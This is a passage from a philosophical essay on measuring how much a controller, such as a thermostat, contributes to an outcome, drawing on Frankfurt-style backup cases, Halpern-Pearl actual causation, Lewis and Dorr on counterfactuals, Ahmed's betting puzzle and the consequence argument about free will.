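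The objection is strong against Flint's claim to cover optimization in general, but it matters little for his account of controllers. The thermostat in the main example also works in one step, by choosing the setting that cancels the error. But the room has a temperature before and after that step, so the engineer can change the starting temperature.

### Which part gets the credit

Convergence is a property of the whole system, and Flint thinks we often can't assign it to a part. In a case from Filan, a person is working to make money and would fail without a liver. Flint argues that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He would drop the question and ask only whether the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. Filan replied that a liver does optimize some things, such as the body's internal balance,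 but that he was asking whether it optimizes income. He thinks it doesn't, and Flint's approach doesn't provide that answer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on *The ground of optimization* that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. This criterion works well for the room. Adding the working thermostat to an ordinary room makes all three starting temperatures lead to 20 degrees, and adding the stuck heater doesn't. The self-correcting room already converges without the thermostat, so adding the thermostat doesn't turn it into an optimizing system.

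But Shah's definition also brings back the liver counterexample, because the person can't work without a liver and tends to end up with a high bank balance with one. An experimenter could distinguish the heater from the liver by holding each one's output at its usual level instead of removing it. If she locks the heater at its usual setting and opens a window, the room stays cold, but if she keeps the liver working at its usual rate and the person loses a job, the person can still find another.

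## When a backup would have produced the same result

Suppose the engineer installs a second thermostat. It checks the temperature after the first one acts and, if the room is off target, brings it to 20 degrees. On a cold morning, the first thermostat warms the room by one degree as usual, and the second makes no correction because the room is already at 20 degrees. The room would have ended at that temperature whatever the first thermostat did.

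It seems odd to deny the first thermostat credit for a degree it added just because an idle backup would have added it otherwise. Philosophers have argued about cases with this structure for decades, though most of those cases involve people.

### Jones and Black

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. He imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide to do it and then do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

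Jones could not have avoided the action, yet Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did, so removing it would not change what happened or why. Frankfurt instead proposes the weaker principle that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He adds that a programmed machine or natural forces could play Black's role.

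Frankfurt's argument also relies on a counterfactual, but he removes Black, the backup, and leaves Jones alone. The scores for controllers instead change what the controller does and leave everything else in place, including any backup.

### A Go player with a stronger substitute

Daniel Filan, who came up with the bottle cap example, later adapted Frankfurt's story in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts playing terrible moves or suddenly dies, Shin will take over and do even better.

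Suppose that Filan would win 80% of games against this opponent and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan, or making him play nonsense, raises his side's chance of winning from 80% to 99% because Shin takes over. If a system optimizes for whatever its presence makes more likely, then Filan was optimizing for a loss. The improbability score avoids this conclusion only because it can't be negative. When Filan wins, he scores −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits.

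One reader replied that the conclusion is not so absurd. If Filan's goal is for his side to win, he falls short by doing anything other than letting Shin play. He may still be optimizing hard for a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. Like Kosoy, the reader would favor simple goals.

That is a fair description of a player who knows about Shin and stays in his seat. But Filan doesn't know about Shin, and the reader admitted that Kosoy's approach has trouble with mistaken agents. In the reader's example, Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. She has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly, and anyone using a measure based on results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

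The reader proposes averaging over all the worlds Alice could be in, given her evidence. In most of them, the button creates paintings. But the average requires a prior, which is a probability for each world before any evidence. The analyst could use one prior for everybody, but then agents with different priors will look silly. She could instead use each agent's own prior, but finding it out may be very hard.

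A thermostat has no beliefs, but the analyst can still average over buildings. If one building in ten has a backup, a random policy succeeds on a cold morning with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ¼ = 0.325, and the thermostat scores 1.6 bits. This baseline varies the starting state as well as the policy, because the starting state includes whether there is a backup. A manufacturer can use the score to judge what the thermostat typically contributes, but it doesn't measure what the thermostat contributed in the room that has a backup.

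### Switching the backup off

If the starting temperature is x and the first thermostat changes it by a, the backup changes it by b = −(x + a). The final temperature, x + a + b, is always 0, which is the target. On the cold morning, x = −1, a = +1 and b = 0.

| What the analyst changes | Backup ready | Backup switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First thermostat's policy | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1/4, 2 bits |
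| First thermostat's reading | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1/2, 1 bit |
| Starting temperature | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1, 0 bits |

With the backup ready, all three scores are 0, as they were in the self-correcting room. Switching the backup off restores the credit for the thermostat's action and for its use of the reading. Redrawing the starting temperature gives 0 either way, because the thermostat succeeds every morning with or without the backup.

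Filan thinks Flint's definition of an optimizing system handles the Go case well, since under it Filan would count as optimizing to win, at least against a weaker opponent. But Flint's definition applies to the whole system. With Shin ready to step in, the game would tend toward a win even if the person playing were hopeless. Likewise, a room with a stuck heater and a backup reaches 20 degrees from all three starting temperatures, and its entropy falls by the full 1.5 bits.

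### Holding the backup fixed

Switching off the backup gives the answer most people would want, but this alone is a poor reason to do it. Research on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event, provides a better reason.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000) discusses two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned without fire A, but many juries would still call A the cause. Halpern and Pearl describe such cases with variables and equations that show how each variable responds to the others. They then test whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause while holding some other variables fixed. They have to restrict what an analyst may hold fixed. Otherwise, she could suppose that fire A never started, and fire B would count as a cause too.

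Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a simpler restriction, which lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have changed the outcome with some set of other variables held at those values. (If the suspected cause has several parts, all must be needed.) In his example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it first. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we may hold that fact fixed. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

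A case in Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, is even closer to the two thermostats. An assassin poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands ready to do it if he doesn't. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are:

- backup poisons the drink = (1 − assassin poisons it) × backup is ready
- victim dies = the larger of "assassin poisons it" and "backup poisons it"

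If the assassin had not poisoned the victim, the backup would have acted and the victim would still have died. But if we hold fixed that the backup did not act, the victim would have lived without the assassin's poison, so the poison was a cause of death.

The same method works on the cold morning. The backup changed the temperature by 0, so we hold b at 0 and replace the first thermostat's policy with one chosen at random. The room ends at the target temperature only if the new setting is +1, which has probability 1/4, so the thermostat scores 2 bits. The backup gets no credit, because disabling it makes no difference while the first thermostat adds its degree.

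*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) justifies holding variables fixed as a way to keep the imagined situation close to the actual one. This is only partly convincing. The imagined backup does nothing, as the real one did that morning, but the imagined room is cold, and the real backup would have turned on the heat in a cold room. Holding the backup fixed therefore preserves a fact about the morning but breaks the rule that the backup follows. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

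### Credit for a mistake

By that standard, the method has a serious problem with controllers. Suppose the first thermostat is stuck at +1 and the room starts a degree too warm. The heater makes it two degrees too warm, and the backup removes both degrees. If we hold the backup's change at −2, the room ends on target only when the heater adds one degree, so the method gives the stuck heater 2 bits for a mistake the backup had to correct. It gives the same score when the room starts on target.

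| Average score over all mornings, random policy | Backup ready | Backup held at its actual change | Backup switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Stuck heater | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and only afterwards the second adds the poison. Most people deny that the antidote saved the victim's life, because without it there would have been no poison. But if we hold fixed that the poison is in the drink, the antidote did save the victim. This case has the same structure as the backup assassin case, so a theory based only on the equations cannot treat them differently.

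Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are and disregard tests that rely on a situation less normal than the actual one. Poison without the antidote would contradict the bodyguards' plan, so that test doesn't count. For the same reason, we could reject a test in which the backup removes two degrees from a room that is only one degree too warm. But a backup that leaves a cold room cold is also malfunctioning, so by this standard the working thermostat would lose its 2 bits too. An analyst could reply that most rooms have no backup, so a room without one is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that people with different rankings will reach different verdicts. They see this as an advantage because people do disagree about causes, but it is less desirable in a measurement.

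For controllers, switching the backup off works better than holding its change fixed, because it shows what the first device would have achieved alone. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a backup. In the self-correcting room, heat from the surrounding building does the same job as a backup. If she removes that heat too, the thermostat scores 2 bits even though the room doesn't need it. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for the thermostat should leave the building's heat and the backup in place and accept the score of 0.

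The method is also less helpful when both devices act. If two arsonists drop matches and either match would burn down the forest, changing one match while holding the other at "lit" makes no difference. Under Halpern's definition, neither match alone is a cause, but the two together are. An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern gives each match partial responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that match. Here k = 1, so each match's responsibility is 1/2.

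Finding the right variables to hold fixed can also take a long time. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the search for a suitable set with a weighted average over many sets, estimated by sampling. In the paper's tests, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while sampling still gave the correct attribution 85% of the time with as many as 89.

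The analyst also chooses the weights. If she gives equal weight to leaving the backup free and holding it at 0, the thermostat's average score on the cold morning is 1 bit. If she instead averages the two probabilities of success first, she gets 5/8, which gives a score of 0.68 bits.

### How the backup knows when to act

The best-known reply to Frankfurt, from the philosophers Robert Kane and David Widerker, concerns how Black knows when to intervene. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain, 2014) describes Widerker's version, in which Jones blushes shortly before deciding to kill Smith, and Black would have intervened if Jones hadn't blushed. Libertarians about free will think that free choices can't be determined in advance, so if the blush shows that conditions already guarantee the decision, they will deny that Jones is responsible. If the decision isn't guaranteed,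 Jones could have blushed and still decided to spare Smith, so he could have done otherwise. Kane adds that if Black waits for the decision itself, he will be too late to prevent it.

Some defenders of Frankfurt have designed backups that need no warning sign. Alfred Mele and David Robb imagine a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set moment unless Jones makes it on his own then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports the objection that blocking every other decision may amount to determining this one. According to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case*, Widerker, who once defended the principle Frankfurt attacked, now thinks it is probably false.

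Cain's own counterexample to Kane involves a controller meant to ensure that an atom is at point P at time t. The atom moves randomly but never jumps. For every whole number n, the controller requires the atom to be within 1/n of a meter of P when less than 1/n of a second remains. If the atom is ever outside this limit, the controller still has time to move it to P. If it always stays within the limit, it must be at P at t, because it can't jump away at the last instant. The controller can therefore guarantee the result without predicting the atom's path, and may never have to touch it.

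The dilemma doesn't carry over to deterministic controllers. Nobody thinks that a thermostat's action must be undetermined for the thermostat to be credited with 2 bits, so a backup could use a perfect warning sign, such as the first thermostat's policy and sensor reading. The backup in the room doesn't need to predict anything, because it only has to correct the temperature, not control a decision as Black does, and can wait until the first thermostat has failed to correct it.

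Another defense of the principle Frankfurt attacked applies more directly. Some philosophers point out that Jones did have a small alternative, because he could have failed to perform the action *on his own*. Critics answer that this alternative is too slight to make him responsible, since in it Black takes over and controls what Jones does.

For the thermostat, this means ranking "20 degrees without the backup's help" above "20 degrees with it". A random policy achieves the better outcome only a quarter of the time, so the thermostat scores 2 bits even with the backup ready. This ranking resembles the suggestion that Filan was trying to win by himself. The owner has a good reason to rank the outcomes this way if the backup runs on expensive electricity, but if she cares only about the final temperature, the thermostat still scores 0.

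## Whether a counterfactual changes the laws or the past

The engineer has swapped policies, corrupted readings and redrawn starting temperatures without asking how any of these changes could have happened. In a deterministic world, last night's complete state and the laws of nature determined that the heater would add a degree this morning. If it had done anything else, either last night's state would have been different or something would have violated those laws.

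Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates the problem with a blink. Most people would say that if you had blinked once more a minute ago, the distant past and the laws would still have been the same. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink. It seems to follow that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked. (The consequence argument, which concludes that determinism rules out free will, has the same structure.) Dorr thinks it implausible that all claims about what would have happened are empty in a deterministic world, because we reason perfectly well about what dominoes and billiard balls would do in simple deterministic worlds. He concludes that we have to give up either the fixed past or the fixed laws.

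### A small miracle

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, lets the counterfactual world break the actual laws, but only briefly and in one place. In his example, President Nixon never presses the nuclear button, but the launch system works perfectly, so it seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. On Lewis's account, this is true only if some world where he presses it and the holocaust follows is more similar to the actual world than any where he presses it and nothing happens. Critics objected that a world without a holocaust is more like ours. Lewis answered by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

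| Imagined world | Match with actual history | Breaches of law |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles launch | Exact until just before he presses | One small one, perhaps a few extra neurons firing |
| No law ever fails | Not exact at any time | None |
| The signal vanishes in the wire | Exact until just before he presses, approximate afterward | Two small ones |
| Every trace vanishes too | Exact before and again soon afterward | One small one and one huge one |

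To make the world with the launch come out as most similar, Lewis ranks what matters:

1. avoiding large, widespread breaches of law
2. extending the region of space and time in which the match is exact
3. avoiding even small breaches
4. approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing

Lewis ranks the world in which no law fails as less similar to ours because its entire past would be different, since two worlds with the same deterministic laws match either always or never. A second breach that only makes the signal vanish does not restore an exact match, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and light from the scene is still travelling into space. Removing every trace would require many different breaches in many places. Lewis thinks this also explains why the future depends on the present but the past does not, because one tiny breach can make two worlds diverge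 but it would take an enormous one to make them match again. Elga (2000) argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis fails to produce this asymmetry in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes.

Lewis allows the immediate past to change a little. If a match was lying a foot from the striking surface, it would have had to reach the surface before anyone could strike it, so the breach of the laws has to come slightly before the strike.

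Lewis also accepts that people sometimes let the past vary. In one example, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this second way of reasoning back-tracking. He thinks that it is correct in some conversations but that we normally hold the past fixed.

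### A slightly different past

Dorr's main argument against Lewis involves Frank, an imaginary philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have come first, so the law would have had an exception and Frank would have spent his career defending a falsehood. Frank could also never regret anything minor, since his life's work would have been wrong if he had acted differently.

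Dorr therefore keeps the laws and lets the whole past be very slightly different. Lewis had doubted this was possible, because small differences tend to grow, and a world with a different present might need an unrecognizable past. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. If the universe had started in a state close enough to its actual one, its history would have stayed as close to actual history as we like for any finite time. The growth of small differences even helps, because it means tiny changes can send a roulette ball to a different number. For each of the other numbers, there is probably a law-abiding history that matches ours almost perfectly until the spin and then has the ball land on that number. Ordinary facts about the past, such as what someone had for breakfast, would still be true.

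A microscopic change to the past isn't always enough. No such change could have brought a big comet down on Washington yesterday, because the comet's path would have had to be different for weeks or years. Astronomers might then have seen it coming and ordered an evacuation. Dorr suggests we could still keep the history of the Earth approximately fixed while letting the comet's history vary.

The obvious objection to Dorr's view is that it makes the state of the early universe depend on whether you blinked. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, find it odd to say that if someone had dropped a cup, the distant past would have been different. Some philosophers would call this backward causation. Dorr points out that Lewis also lets the recent past depend on the present, so neither of them can treat such dependence as enough for causation. He also argues that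 the odd consequences of his view are easier to accept than those of Lewis's. Suppose someone stakes her career on the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, rule out a glass of water on her lectern. Dorr has to say that she would have been wrong if there had been a glass there, but this is much less strange than what Lewis has to say about Frank.

Holguín and Teitel argue in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* that this debate ignores how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. For the thermostat, at least, the choice between Lewis and Dorr makes little difference. Suppose the heater had cooled the room by one degree this morning. On both accounts, the room starts out as cold as it actually was. On Lewis's, a tiny breach of the laws in the circuit changes the heater's setting, while on Dorr's, a slightly different past leads to an electrical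 fluctuation, or perhaps a technician's visit, that changes it. Either way, the room goes from 19 degrees to 18. Microscopic differences in the past don't affect a score that depends only on the final temperature, but the score can change if the starting temperature also varies.

### Where the change enters

Lewis's method fits two of the engineer's three changes well. To replace the heater's action, she imagines the morning going exactly as it did until a breach of the laws just before the heater acts. To replace the reading, she places the breach a moment earlier, in the wire from the sensor. Replacing the policy by hand works the same way, with the breach in the thermostat's memory, and the room stays cold in every case.

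If the engineer supposes a warmer starting temperature, the laws still hold from 6:00 onward. But the room must have become warm somehow, and she could explain this with a small miracle, a local violation of the laws, the evening before. She avoids having to explain it only because her analysis begins at 6:00.

On Dorr's account, a thermostat is also a harder case than a roulette wheel, because engineers build thermostats to ignore tiny disturbances. An improbable fluctuation could still change the setting, but Dorr doesn't always choose the latest possible change. When Fred tells Mary on the phone that he would hug her if he were there, we imagine that he traveled to her in some normal way, not that a freak gust of wind carried him across town. Similarly, to consider what would have happened "if the thermostat had had a different policy", we may need to imagine that a technician changed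 it last week.

### Overriding an equation or changing its inputs

Causal models, like the one with the two assassins, make the contrast more precise. They have equations and background variables, whose values come from outside the model. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, an intervention overrides the equation for one variable and leaves the background variables unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes the alternative, which keeps every equation and changes the background variables.

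A firing squad illustrates the difference between intervention and backtracking. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What if one rifleman hadn't shot? An intervention stops only that rifleman, so the other still kills the prisoner. Backtracking keeps the rule that both riflemen shoot whenever the captain signals, so the captain must not have signaled, the court must not have ordered the execution, and the prisoner lives.

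One of the four equations for the thermostat sets the starting temperature, which is the background variable. The other three describe the sensor, the policy and the physics of the room. The room actually started at 19 degrees and ended at 20.

| What if, this morning... | Intervention | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| the sensor had read "warm"? | Room starts at 19, ends at 18 | Room starts at 21, ends at 20 |
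| the heater had subtracted a degree? | Room starts at 19, ends at 18 | Room starts at 21, ends at 20 |
| the heater had added two degrees? | Room starts at 19, ends at 21 | No solution |

Backtracking can't answer the last question because no room temperature makes this thermostat add two degrees. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that backtracking, unlike an intervention, can't produce an event that the equations rule out.

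The two methods also give different scores. If the engineer shuffles the readings by intervention, the thermostat scores 1 bit on a cold morning, as before. If she backtracks, she also changes the room's starting temperature to match each new reading, so the thermostat always succeeds and scores 0.

Backtracking can give several answers when there is more than one background variable. Suppose the sensor misreads the temperature on one morning in 100, with the two possible wrong readings equally likely. A "warm" reading could mean a warm room or a mistake. In the account by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the analyst supplies a probability for each alternative background, given the actual one. She could favor backgrounds close to the actual one, or ignore what happened and use the usual frequencies. With the usual frequencies, a "warm" reading nearly always comes from a warm room, and the thermostat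 succeeds with probability 0.985. If she insists that the room was still cold, the sensor must have made a mistake, and the thermostat is certain to fail, as it is under an intervention.

Backtracking has a more serious limitation as a measure of control: it can't distinguish between causal structures that always produce the same results. A heater that gets its settings from a perfect forecast and ignores the sensor has the same starting temperature, reading, setting and final temperature as the thermostat every morning, so all their backtracking counterfactuals are the same. An intervention can distinguish them. If the engineer forces the sensor to read "warm" in a cold room, the thermostat makes the room colder, but the heater that uses the forecast still warms it.

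Backtracking is more useful for diagnosis. If the owner finds the heater cooling the room, she will want to know what happened earlier to cause it. Probably the room was warm or the reading was wrong. People seem to switch between the two methods depending on the question. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly didn't when asked about its effects.

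### A policy is also part of the state

Like the missile's guidance circuit, the memory chip that holds a thermostat's policy is part of the complete state of the world at 6:00. Let m be the table of settings in the chip, so that the action is a = m(s) and the final temperature is y = x + m(x). Replacing the table changes no equation, because m is now a background variable, like x.

Replacing the policy and changing the temperature then differ only in which part of the starting state the engineer redraws, and the scores are still 2 bits and 0 bits. Redrawing both independently also gives 2 bits, because a random table has a 1/4 chance of being right at any of the three starting temperatures.

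Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the same method works for any intervention. They add a background variable that acts as a switch. In its normal position, an equation works as usual, and in any other position, the switch sets the result directly. An intervention is then a different position of the switch, and every equation of the larger model still holds. This is physically reasonable, because "the thermostat adds a degree when the room is cold" is not a law of nature, and a technician can make it false without violating one.

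The analyst still has to say when the change happens. Suppose the building's boiler has a computer that copies the thermostat's table at midnight. The computer calculates which of the three starting temperatures the table can correct, then brings the room to the coldest of these by 6:00 to save fuel. The working thermostat can correct all three, so the room starts at 19 degrees.

If the engineer installs a random table at 6:00, the room is still at 19 degrees, and the score is 2 bits as usual. If she installs it at 11 the night before, the boiler prepares the room for the new table. This fails only if none of the table's three entries is correct, which has probability (3/4)³ = 27/64, so the probability of success is 37/64 and the score is only about 0.8 bits. The later replacement is right for someone who might reprogram the thermostat this morning, but the earlier one is better for someone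 deciding which thermostat to install.

### A bet on the distant past

The time of the change can also determine what a person ought to do. Ahmed gives an example he calls Betting on the Past in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). His draft *Causal Decision Theory is false* works through it in detail. Suzie believes in determinism and has to take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now take Bet 2.

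| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Yet Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected results, judged by what would happen if the agent performed it. On Lewis's reading, the world in 10 million BC would have been the same whichever bet Suzie took. If she gives P a probability of p, the bets are worth, in dollars:

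- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

So she should take Bet 1, although she knows that anyone who takes it will lose a dollar. If the laws stay fixed and the past can vary, P would be false if she took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she should take Bet 2. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that combining Dorr's counterfactuals with causal decision theory gives this result.

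Ahmed thinks Bet 2 is obviously right, and reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, agreed. Suzie can win $10 by taking Bet 1 only if something breaks the laws of nature, which she is certain won't happen. He concludes that causal decision theory is false. He prefers evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world and so recommends Bet 2.

Causal decision theorists could reply that Suzie isn't really choosing if the past determines her bet. Ahmed answers that people need advice whether or not they are free in that sense, and that the problem doesn't require determinism. Suppose the laws make it only 80% likely that the past state matches the bet she takes. Bet 1 wins $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. Bet 1 would still do better than Bet 2 whatever the past state was, but it would lose 20 cents on average while Bet 2 gained 20.

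Another reply is to exclude the outcomes that can't happen. Suzie can't win $10 or lose $10 without a miracle, so only the $1 loss and the $1 win remain, and Bet 2 is better. Ahmed objects that this abandons causal decision theory, which asks what would happen if the agent acted differently even when she won't. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Solomon argues that the difficulty is deeper because an act is inconsistent with a state that rules it out, so the pair has no sensible value. Williamson and Sandgren accept that the theory needs changing. In their version, an agent ignores any outcome that she knows would violate the actual laws and adjusts the remaining probabilities.

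Dorr's solution changes the counterfactuals instead of the decision theory. It also handles a related bet of Ahmed's, in which Alice must affirm or deny a deterministic law that she is almost sure is true, and cares only about speaking truly. On Lewis's reading, if the law is true, it would have been false had she chosen differently, because her choosing differently would have required a miracle. So if she affirms the law, she would also have spoken truly by denying it, and if she denies it, she would also have spoken falsely by affirming it. Denying the law therefore never looks worse than affirming it, however confident she is that it is true. If the laws stay fixed, she should affirm it.

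Williamson and Sandgren turn this argument against Dorr. Suppose Alice has excellent evidence that the universe was once in some exact state, and must affirm or deny that it was. If that state and the laws determine her choice, then on Dorr's view the state would have been different had she chosen otherwise. So denying that the universe was in that state never looks worse to her than affirming it, even though she is almost sure that it was. This objection is weaker than the one to Lewis, because a description of the state would have to be precise enough to settle what Alice says, and Dorr points out that no human could formulate one. But causal decision theorists have less reason to dismiss the case as far-fetched, because their own favorite example is far-fetched too.

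That example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents of the closed box are already settled. Ahmed thinks it is arbitrary for a theory to keep this advice but let the past vary in his bets. Dorr disagrees because taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more, whatever is in the closed box.

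Williamson and Sandgren prefer to keep both the past and the laws fixed. They allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws determine that Alice affirms the law but she denies it anyway. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, likewise thinks that neither the laws nor the initial conditions seem to depend on what we choose. Keeping both fixed gives the right advice about the law and about the exact state, but with the past fixed, Suzie should again take Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren therefore also need their rule about ignoring outcomes that break the laws.

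Perhaps no single way of supposing that someone acts can satisfy every intuition. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga argues that no such method can support both affirming a well-supported deterministic law and taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem that depends on the same law. Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) instead lets the method vary, arguing that whether an agent should follow causal or evidential decision theory depends on whether she thinks that facts she can't affect determine her action.

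A rule against impossible outcomes needn't rule out all late changes. If someone reprograms the thermostat at 6:00, it can run a new table in a room that the boiler prepared for the old one. But Suzie can't take Bet 1 in a world whose past and laws determine that she takes Bet 2.

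## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

If the past and the laws of nature determine that Suzie takes Bet 2, it seems to follow that she couldn't have taken Bet 1. Incompatibilists about free will conclude the same about every action in a deterministic world. Compatibilists think that a determined agent can still be free, and they are probably the majority of professional philosophers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of them chose that label.

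Many compatibilists look for a sense of "could have done otherwise" that is true of determined agents. They vary the agent's decision, the reasons she faces, or the circumstances, which are roughly the three changes the engineer made to the thermostat.

### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), Peter van Inwagen imagines a judge who could save a condemned man by raising his hand at time T. After calm deliberation, the judge keeps his hand down and the man dies. Nobody has drugged, threatened or tied up the judge.

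Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some time before the judge's birth, let P describe its state at T, and let L be all the laws of physics. To "render a proposition false" is to bring about something that guarantees its falsehood. The argument then goes:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. A raised hand at T would have meant that P was false.
3. So if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
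4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L entail P, he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The first premise is the definition of determinism, and the next two hold because P describes a world in which the judge's hand is down. The fourth relies on the logical rule that if one claim entails another, anything that guarantees that the second is false also guarantees that the first is false.

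To support the fifth premise, van Inwagen considers the claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can render this claim false only by visiting Alaska, because he cannot change what happened in 1588. P₀ also concerns the past, so the judge could render the conjunction of P₀ and L false only by rendering L false.

The argument depends most on its sixth premise. Suppose that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build an accelerator that pushed protons to twice that speed. He never builds it because it would cost too much. Then "nothing travels faster than light" is true, but it isn't a law, since someone could have refuted it by experiment. Van Inwagen concludes that if anyone can render a proposition false, it is not a law of physics.

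The argument doesn't depend on the judge's psychology, so it applies to any agent and any act the agent didn't perform. If it makes sense to say that a thermostat "can" do things, the same seven steps show that it couldn't have cooled the cold room.

### Two ways to render a law false

David Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that "could have rendered false" is ambiguous. In the weak sense, it means the judge could have done something such that, if he had done it, the proposition would have been false. In the strong sense, it means his act, or something it caused, would itself have made the proposition false.

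On Lewis's view of counterfactuals, if the judge had raised his hand, a small miracle would have happened shortly beforehand, perhaps in his brain. A law would have been false, but raising his hand would not have broken it or caused anything else to break it. The judge could therefore have rendered L false in the weak sense, so the sixth premise is wrong.

In the strong sense, the sixth premise is true but the fifth fails. A raised hand contradicts the combination of P₀ and L, but it doesn't contradict L alone, because hands go up all the time without violating any law. The argument thus works only if the phrase changes its meaning halfway through. Van Inwagen's accelerator doesn't help him here, because the protons themselves would break the supposed law. (Someone who prefers Dorr's counterfactuals can reject the fifth premise instead, since on that view the distant past would have been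 slightly different.)

Van Inwagen thinks Lewis's reply fails because it still requires free agents to be able to perform miracles. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, rejects this charge but argues that, given his beliefs about laws, Lewis can't rule out that people are able to perform miracles. She thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to fix this.

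Lewis's reply at least shows that the consequence argument depends on a disputed view of what "could" means. But Lewis assumes "the judge was able to raise his hand" in order to defend it, and he still needs to explain what makes it true.

### Changing the decision

In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore said that he could have walked a mile in 20 minutes one morning but couldn't have run two miles in five minutes, although he did neither. He suggested that "I could have" here means "I would have, if I had chosen". J. L. Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956) sets out this explanation before attacking it. Determinists can accept Moore's explanation, because a different choice would have been a different cause, and different causes often have different effects. The judge could have raised his hand in this sense, but a paralyzed judge could not have.

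Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer objected that a person may be unable to make the choice. In Lehrer's example, from 1968, someone offers him a bowl of small red candies. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he can't take one. Moore's defenders could add that the person must also have been able to choose differently. But if they explain that ability in the same way, as what he would have chosen if he had chosen to choose it, the same objection applies.

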